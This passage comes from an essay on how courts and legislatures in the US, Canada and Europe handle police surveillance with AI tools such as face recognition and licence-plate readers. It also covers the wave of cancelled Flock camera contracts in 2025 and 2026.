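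Software that can trace any pedestrian through a city's cameras would help police find a gunman, but officers with footage of a shooting will often have enough evidence for a warrant, so requiring one would hinder them little. People might stay away from a psychiatrist, a mosque or a protest if they knew that an officer could retrace their steps. Tokson cites a study that found a comparable effect online, where Google searches for sensitive terms fell after Snowden's leak. A judge could reasonably require a warrant for the tracing while allowing police to receive alerts for stolen cars without one.

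The test's third question is what people would do if a practice "hypothetically became widespread and well-known". The answer should therefore not change as cameras spread, and campaigners who publicise the cameras would not weaken the legal case against them.

Protection could still shrink in two other ways. If people become resigned to surveillance, they may stop avoiding clinics and protests, and a judge looking for changes in behaviour will find less harm. As the software improves, it can also help police solve more crimes, which strengthens the argument for using it without a warrant, even as it reveals more about everyone else.

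The main objection is that the test lets judges choose the result. Privacy and crime control have no common unit, so two judges could agree on every fact and still weigh the two differently. Tokson admits that the test is complex and that legislatures may be better suited to predicting a policy's effects. He replies that judges already make policy choices under the expectation test without saying so. Judges would also only have to rate a harm somewhere between low and high, which is easier than putting a price on it. In one experiment, mock jurors ranked wrongdoing consistently but awarded very different sums of money.

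There is some evidence that judges are more consistent than the objection suggests. Tokson's *The Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy* examined more than 40 Supreme Court decisions on expectations of privacy and found the same three considerations behind them: how intimate the place or thing was, how much information police sought, and how much the investigation cost. But consistency does not guarantee protection. In *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984), the precedent Tokson offers for open balancing, the Court weighed prison security against a prisoner's privacy and held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the cell at all.

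### Canada's normative standard

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. As in the United States, courts decide whether an inspection is a search by asking whether the person had a reasonable privacy interest. The Supreme Court of Canada has said explicitly that this standard is normative, meaning that it concerns the privacy people should be able to expect, so the Court's decisions show what effect such a standard has.

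In 1999, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police were investigating tips that Walter Tessling was growing marijuana. Electricity records and surveillance of his house showed nothing unusual. Officers then flew a heat-sensing camera over the house without a warrant. They used the picture and the tips to get a search warrant, and found marijuana and several guns.

In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), Justice Ian Binnie wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada that people do not automatically lose protection when they expect less privacy, because an expectation of privacy is "a normative rather than a descriptive standard". Ordinary people would therefore keep their rights even if they came to fear that someone was tapping their phones, as he thought they might when shops sold more snooping devices. He gave the same answer for people like Gordon Liddy, one of the Watergate conspirators, who turned up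 his radio to cover private conversations because he thought he was being bugged.

Tessling still lost. Binnie concluded that the police had learned very little from the picture. The camera could not see through walls or even windows, and could not distinguish one source of heat from another. The picture revealed no intimate details of life in the house and could not have justified a warrant by itself. Binnie also thought the question of whether a device was in "general public use" was too vague to be helpful. He wanted courts to judge a technology by what it could do at the time and deal with improvements as they came.

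Under the normative standard, therefore, Tessling could not lose because surveillance had become familiar, but he could still lose, and did, because the judges found the information trivial. Americans in his position were better off in 2004, since *Kyllo* required a warrant. But Americans may lose that protection if thermal cameras become common, while Canadians may gain it if the cameras become more revealing. If courts applied Binnie's approach to street cameras, a pedestrian's claim would grow stronger with each improvement in the software, but police could use each version until a court decided that it revealed too much.

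Judges applying a normative standard must still decide which norms to apply. In *R. v. Ward* (2012), quoted in the blog post *Reasonable expectation of privacy* (2012), the Ontario Court of Appeal said that a judge applying the standard is "making a value judgment more than a finding of fact". The court rejected Ward's challenge to the police's use of an internet provider to identify the customer behind an online address. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada applied the same standard and unanimously held that a similar request was a search.

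Part of the disagreement is about whom people should be protected from. Stewart's *Normative Foundations for Reasonable Expectations of Privacy* (2011) distinguishes two approaches in the Canadian cases. Under the "risk approach", judges ask how secure the place or information was against the world at large. Under the "surveillance approach", they ask whether a reasonable person would anticipate that the state could enter the place or get the information without legal authorisation. Stewart prefers the surveillance approach, and it holds up better as private cameras spread, because a neighbour's doorbell camera has no bearing on what police may do. But it also depends on what a reasonable person would predict, and in a city where police have searched camera footage without a warrant for twenty years, a reasonable person might well anticipate such searches.

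Stewart uses the two approaches to explain the split in *R. v. Gomboc* (2010). Police had asked a power company to install a device that recorded how Gomboc's house used electricity over time. Four judges thought the record revealed too little to deserve protection. Three others upheld the police action largely because a regulation let the company share customer data unless the customer objected. Gomboc lost even though the standard was normative, partly because rules that few customers are likely to have read had lowered what he was entitled to expect.

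Since then, the Supreme Court of Canada has mostly extended protection:

- In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), it held that a man could reasonably expect privacy in text messages that police found on another person's phone.
- In *R. v. Jarvis* (2019), a teacher had secretly filmed female students with a camera hidden in a pen. The school already had security cameras, but the court held that the students could still expect not to be filmed in this way. It added that people's reasonable expectations do not necessarily shrink because technology makes recording easier. The charge was voyeurism, but the court drew on its search cases.
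- In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), it held by five votes to four that police conducted a search when they asked a payment company for the internet addresses behind some suspicious purchases.
- In *R. v. Campbell* (2024), it held that a man could expect privacy in texts he had sent to a drug dealer, whose phone police were using to pose as the dealer. It allowed the evidence because the search was urgent.

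*Bykovets* matters most for AI. The dissenters' reasoning resembled Binnie's in *Tessling*. They argued that an internet address reveals little on its own and that police still needed a court order to learn the customer's name. The majority considered what the address could reveal when combined with other data, much of it held by private companies. If judges treated plate records or faceprints that way, protection would grow as more databases became available for matching. The case is the best evidence that a normative standard can preserve protection as technology spreads, but one vote would have changed the result. None of these cases concerned a camera network that follows people through public streets.

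### Europe's lower threshold

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. The European Court of Human Rights first asks whether the state has interfered with it. If so, the state must show that it acted under a sufficiently clear law, pursued a legitimate aim, and did no more than was necessary in a democratic society. A reasonable expectation of privacy is relevant to whether there was an interference but does not decide it.

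In *P.G. and J.H. v. United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that a person's expectations of privacy could be a significant factor, but not necessarily a conclusive one, in deciding whether surveillance interferes with private life. British police suspected two men of planning an armed robbery and bugged a flat. After the men refused to give voice samples, officers secretly recorded them in the police station. The government argued that this was not an interference, because the police wanted only the sound of their voices, which anyone could hear. The court disagreed. It reasoned that a guard who watches a street on a screen sees only what a passer-by could see, but private life may be affected once someone makes a systematic or permanent record. Britain lost because it had no law regulating the recordings.

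American courts have struggled to decide how many cameras it takes before drivers have a claim. Under the reasoning in *P.G. and J.H.*, a single plate reader that keeps a searchable log may be enough for an interference, and the number of cameras elsewhere does not reduce that protection. But unlike a search in the United States, which ordinarily requires a warrant, an interference does not automatically require one. The state can often justify it by passing a clear law with safeguards.

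Russia did not have such safeguards in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used face recognition to identify him and then to find him on the metro. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration. The European court held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It found face recognition highly intrusive and its use against a peaceful protester incompatible with a democratic society. It did not treat the large number of cameras in Moscow as weakening his claim. But Russia had left the Convention system in 2022, so the ruling was unlikely to change anything for metro passengers.

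The English courts considered a more restrained system in *R (Bridges) v. Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Police in Cardiff scanned the faces of people passing a camera, compared them with a watchlist and deleted the data almost immediately if there was no match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras while shopping and at a protest. The courts accepted that even a momentary scan interfered with his private life. The Court of Appeal ruled the deployments unlawful because police policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

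Bridges won, but the Court of Appeal rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The judges thought that the effect on him was negligible and that scanning many other people did not make it weightier. This is the opposite of the aggregation theory. If each scan counts for almost nothing and judges do not add them up, police can justify scanning a whole city as easily as one street, provided the rules are clear. The ruling led South Wales Police to improve its policies, but the force then resumed scanning, and British forces have since used the technology much more widely.

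### When the analysis is the intrusion

German constitutional law depends even less on expectations. In a 1983 census case, the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which lets people decide in principle how others use their personal data. The judges reasoned that no data is trivial once computers can combine it. In 2018, they held that an automatic number plate check interferes with the rights of every driver it records, even if there is no match and police delete the record at once.

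The court applied this right to data analysis in February 2023. A law in Hesse let police search and link their databases, which they did with software from the American company Palantir, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. The judges held that analysing data the police already lawfully had was a further interference with the right, because the software could produce new knowledge about people and build a nearly full profile of them. Both laws allowed this for too many kinds of data and on too little suspicion. The court struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace its own.

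The German ruling addresses the largest gap in American law, where *Kyllo* treats an inference as not being a search. Under the ruling, adding AI to an existing camera network can require new legal justification. More revealing analysis requires stronger grounds, so the protection increases as the software becomes more powerful. But the court did not forbid the analysis. Hesse passed a narrower law, and its police continued to use the software.

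### Warning signs and slow change

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's privacy regulators, addressed Amsterdam's problem of the television announcement in its guidelines on video devices (2020). The guidelines mainly concern businesses and other organisations that run cameras under EU data protection law. These organisations must often consider what the people they film can reasonably expect. The board advises that warning signs are irrelevant to that question, so a shop cannot make its cameras acceptable by telling customers about them at the door. This approach avoids Tokson's worry that a sign under every camera would weaken people's rights.

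The guidelines are less effective against gradual change. Their test is what an objective observer would expect in the situation. They give the example of a bank customer, who may expect cameras inside the bank or at the cash machine. People do not expect them in a sauna or a doctor's treatment room. Cameras in banks are expected largely because banks have had them for decades. If gyms and restaurants all installed face recognition, an objective observer might come to expect it there, without anyone relying on a sign.

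The European Court's test of what is necessary in a democratic society has a similar weakness. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the judges ruled against Britain for keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people it had not convicted. One reason was that other European countries had stricter rules, which left Britain less room to choose its own. That argument protects people only while most countries show restraint. If most of them adopted live face recognition, a government could cite their practice in its defence.

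Normative wording has therefore prevented the simplest kind of erosion, in which people lose their rights because they know they are being watched. But it did not help Tessling or Gomboc, and it gave opposite results in *Ward* and *Spencer*. The stronger protection in the European cases comes from more specific rules. Recording people systematically needs a legal basis and, in Germany, so does analysing the records. These rules apply however common cameras are, but governments can still authorise a great deal of surveillance by passing a law that meets these requirements.

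## What lawmakers did as the tools spread

A statutory ban on police face recognition does not depend on what people expect, so it holds however many shops install the technology, until the legislature changes the law. But legislators and voters can also get used to cameras, and Hartzog and colleagues predicted that they would stop resisting them. Since 2019, American states and cities have both loosened and tightened their rules on surveillance.

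### Bans that did not last

In July 2021, Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it. Eight months later, lawmakers approved a bill authorising it. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reports their reasons. Senator Scott Surovell, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, said the technology would help police solve and prosecute crimes. Several lawmakers said they had seen the ban as a temporary measure while they evaluated the technology. Delegate Glenn Davis, a Republican, argued that officers already looked through hundreds of social media photographs by hand and that the software would do the same job.

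Davis comes closest to the circularity argument by using a familiar practice to justify a more powerful one. But Virginians had not had time to get used to face recognition by their local police, who could not lawfully use it during those eight months.

The 2022 act was fairly strict. It listed 14 permitted uses, such as identifying someone whom officers reasonably suspected of a crime. It required at least 98 per cent accuracy in federal tests and barred police from tracking an identified person through public places in real time or using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), published by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, stresses that the act had support from both parties. The ACLU of Virginia replied that the ban had also had support from both parties, and that nearly 900 people had emailed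 the governor asking for a veto.

Police then almost never used their new power. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. When the agency surveyed departments, 151 of 154 said they had not used it. Most of those had never considered it, usually because they lacked the money or because the idea had not come up. Of the three that had used it, two had not reported it because they wanted to protect investigations, and the third had not known that it had to report. These self-reports may miss some use, but they suggest that Virginia loosened its law well before the technology spread among its police.

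The act also had an expiry date. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows the authorisation for campus police ending on 1 July 2026 and the wording of the 2021 ban replacing it. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for police, lists the whole act as expiring. Tokson points out that interest groups can block laws more easily than others can pass them. This usually favours new surveillance tools, but an expiry date reverses the advantage, because supporters of face recognition had to win another vote to keep it. The State Police are an exception, because the 2021 ban never covered them. When the act expired, they lost its limits as well as its permission.

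New Orleans banned police face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising, the city council let officers use it to investigate violent crimes by sending a still picture to trained examiners. In May 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that a private camera network, Project NOLA, had for about two years been sending officers live alerts when its cameras recognised a wanted person. This went beyond what the council had allowed, and officers had not asked it for permission. The police superintendent had paused the alerts a month before the report.

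In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. The same ordinance required elected supervisors to approve other surveillance tools. In March 2024, about 54 per cent of voters supported Proposition E, which lets police try a new tool for a year before seeking approval and makes it easier for them to use drones and public cameras. Mayor London Breed promoted it as a way to fight crime despite a shortage of officers. The measure did not repeal the face-recognition ban, though opponents feared that police would use the trial year to get around it.

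Crime was the main reason politicians gave in all three places. Nobody argued that residents no longer minded being recognised. Familiarity may still have made voters more receptive, but politicians would have little reason to mention it, so their speeches are weak evidence either way.

### Bought for one purpose, used for another

Surveillance can also expand without any change in the law. In 2016, San Diego approved streetlights with sensors to save energy and count traffic. Two years later, police began using video from them to investigate crimes, and many residents found out only afterwards. After protests, the city cut off access in 2020 and later passed an oversight ordinance. In 2023, the council approved a new network of streetlight cameras with plate readers, this time openly for the police. *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), published by the campaign site DeFlock The USA, reports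 that the council voted unanimously in November 2026 to shut the plate readers off. *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), from the newsletter Crow's Nest, says the order covered 500 cameras. A study of San Diego would have found a different trend in 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2026.

Agencies have also used plate-reader data beyond its original purpose. California has restricted the sharing of such data since 2016, but in May 2026 San Francisco police found that a regional intelligence center had searched the city's records 299 times in about a year for federal and out-of-state agencies. Cushing reports in *license plate readers*, a collection of Techdirt commentary, that the department put this at 0.005 per cent of all searches, which implies about six million in total. Cushing objects that an audit for one kind of violation shows little about whether the other searches were proper.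 Crow's Nest reports that officers in Norfolk gave "protestor identification" as a reason for a search. TechSpot (2026) cites reports that federal agents used Flock's cameras to identify people at a gun show and that the Border Patrol uses AI to look for suspicious driving patterns.

### Deleting the record

Some states have limited how long police may keep license plate data. New Hampshire has the strictest rule, which requires police to delete the data within three minutes unless the plate matches one they are looking for. Breached.company, a security news site, points out that police can still get an alert for a stolen car but cannot build a history of anyone's movements. Adding cameras would not weaken this limit, though legislators could repeal it.

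Virginia's 21-day limit leaves police with a searchable history, which becomes more detailed as cameras are added. The state banned sharing the data with outsiders after agencies across the country had searched records from towns as small as Bridgewater. Since July 2026, the Code of Virginia has also required contracts to state that the police agency owns the data. That would have met one objection of the Los Angeles police, who declined to renew with Flock in July because the terms gave the company ownership of the data, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

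Executive orders can take effect faster than statutes. On 28 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas blocked state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Three days later, Florida's transport department barred all plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had said that a trip to a petrol station was "really none of the government's damn business". Both governors are Republicans. A later governor could reverse either decision. North Carolina instead made its plate readers permanent, Crow's Nest reported in November.

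Flock has also said it will cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven. That would help drivers, but it could weaken their constitutional claims, because the aggregation theory depends on police having a long record to search.

### A lost dog and a cancelled partnership

During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Ring advertised a feature called Search Party, which uses AI to search footage from neighbours' cameras for a lost dog. Many viewers saw that the same system could look for a person. Within days, Ring called off a partnership with Flock announced the previous October. Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, reports that cities including Boston, Flagstaff and Santa Clara then suspended or ended their Flock contracts, although the advertisement had nothing to do with Flock.

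Ring cameras were already familiar and installed on millions of homes. People had accepted a camera that showed them their own doorstep, but many objected when they learned that a company could search the whole street at once. This fits the survey evidence that people care more about a camera's purpose than its presence.

The advertisement did not start the backlash against plate readers, though. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) counted at least 23 places that ended, cancelled or rejected Flock programs in 2025. Michigan Public (2026) traces many of the local campaigns to fears that federal immigration officers would use the data. The council in Mountain View, California, voted unanimously in February 2026 to end its contract after learning of unauthorised access to its data (Lee, 2026, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*).

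### How many contracts ended

The fullest count, by the Institute for Justice (2026), lists 284 local governments that cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them lapse between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. It leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. It appears to count at least two places twice, which makes little difference to the total.

Other counts are smaller because they end earlier or use different rules. The ACLU counted more than 55 places in the year to July 2026 (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*). By late August, the campaign group Secure Justice had counted 214 since 2021. Its *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and relies on volunteers, but the acceleration it recorded was probably real, because the monthly number rose fourfold to about 90 between July and August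 with no change in method.

Flock replied that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, but it did not say how many new customers it had. "Nonrenewals" may also leave out contracts that ended early, which make up most of the Institute for Justice's list. Still, the company says more than 5,000 communities use its products, so the network could have kept growing while hundreds of places left it. Nobody can work out what share of councils that considered the question kept their cameras, because there is no matching public list of renewals and new contracts.

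The organisations doing the counting also oppose the cameras, and the Institute for Justice is suing two cities over them, so their totals are worth checking. But each entry in the institute's database links to a source, and some of the reasons listed don't help its cause. Salida, Colorado, cancelled because the cameras had produced few results. Itasca County, Minnesota, called the program "easy money to cut". Hewitt, Texas, lost its state funding, and St. Louis County, Minnesota, gave up after thieves took half its cameras. Most entries, though, mention residents' objections, privacy or misuse. The police chief of Martinsville, Virginia, said, "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system".

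### Did people object to the cameras or to the scandals?

Several places cancelled before their cameras were running or within weeks of switching them on. Grafton, Massachusetts, ended its contract after one month, and the sheriff of Oceana County, Michigan, stopped a 90-day trial after one week. Residents had little time to get used to the cameras or be harmed by them, so they were presumably reacting to news from elsewhere. In 2026 that news included accusations that officers had used Flock to follow former partners. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock data.

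In other places, the cameras had been in use for years before people objected. Falayi (2026) examined thousands of public documents for *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* and found that local officials often knew little about how Flock's system collected, shared and stored data. When a resident asked the police chief at the College of William & Mary how the university's data was shared, the chief asked Flock, which sent a script that did not directly answer the question. A Flock training document advised police not to argue about mass surveillance, since "you are not going to convince opponents that it's not". Brad Lehmann, a former officer who teaches criminal justice, said police had not expected so much controversy. Virginia had 5,500 surveillance cameras on its roads by July 2026 (Perrotta, 2026, *Virginia's State of Surveillance*),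 but residents had not become indifferent to them.

Scandal therefore seems to explain the timing better than prevalence does, but the two are connected. When towns share a network, thousands of officers have access to the same records, so there are more abuses to discover, and each one matters to every town on the network. Scandal does not always lead to cancellation. Atlanta's mayor ordered a 30-day review after eight officers in neighbouring DeKalb County were among those accused of abusing the system. The Atlanta area, where Flock is based, reportedly has about 5,000 of the cameras.

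Cancellations can also lead to more cancellations, because a shared database becomes less useful as members leave. Richmond's mayor decided not to renew the city's contract partly because the tool was "less useful" once other local governments had left. In a constitutional challenge, a defendant could cite the cancellations as evidence that society does not accept the cameras, much as Judge Davis cited Virginia's statute as evidence that it did. But a smaller network also makes it harder to prove that police recorded all of anyone's movements.

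Cancelling a contract does not ban the technology, and some cities have replaced Flock with Axon, according to Breached.company. But Centers (2026) reports in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* that Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its license plate readers and said it would not hire another supplier. Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon cameras on the night it cancelled Flock's. El Paso's council shut down 150 cameras and barred officials from installing more without its approval. Cities have limited control over cameras run by other governments, however. Asheville, North Carolina, ended its contract, but other local governments still have cameras inside the city.

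A handful of prominent cases show that familiarity with a surveillance technology does not reliably lead to acceptance, but they cannot show whether its spread causes backlash. Plate readers were widespread when councils turned against them, while Virginia relaxed its ban on face recognition when hardly any of its police used it. However, these decisions also came at times when the public had different concerns. Lawmakers relaxed the bans when crime was the main worry, and councils cancelled plate readers when many residents feared immigration raids and police abuse.

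### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act has restricted live face recognition by police since 2 February 2025. Article 5 forbids police to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, using their faces or other biometric data, except for three purposes:

1. searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
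2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack; and
3. finding suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and may set stricter rules. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act allows on easier terms. The Act also largely forbids software that uses biometric data to infer someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. *Kyllo* offers Americans little protection against such inferences.

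Member states have responded very differently. Czech police had routinely used face recognition at Prague's airport since 2018, but switched it off in August 2025 after campaigners argued that the Act had made it illegal. In Germany, Hesse's police used the Act's exceptions to begin live face recognition around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025, with a judge's approval.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament made it possible to prohibit Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended a prohibited event. Attending is a minor offence, much less serious than the crimes on the Act's list. Whether the Act forbids this depends partly on how quickly police match the pictures, because matching them days later is not "real-time" identification. A very large crowd still marched in Budapest that June, and police said they would not pursue participants.

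Britain, which is outside the EU, has no statute specifically on police face recognition. Forces rely on general powers and on policies they improved after the *Bridges* ruling. In December 2025, the government opened a ten-week consultation on a dedicated law, which could also cover software that infers emotions or behaviour. It presented the law partly as a way to let police use the technology more widely. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, ministers announced that the number of vans with live face recognition would rise from ten to 50.

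Police use of these tools has continued to spread, though unevenly. In November 2026, according to Crow's Nest, police used face recognition in Southampton, Avon and Somerset Police postponed a deployment in Bath, and Police Scotland was testing AI search software on 100 cameras in Aberdeen. When Parliament considers a law, police forces will already be scanning crowds, so its members are more likely to argue about who approves a deployment and who goes on the watchlist than about whether police should scan faces at all.
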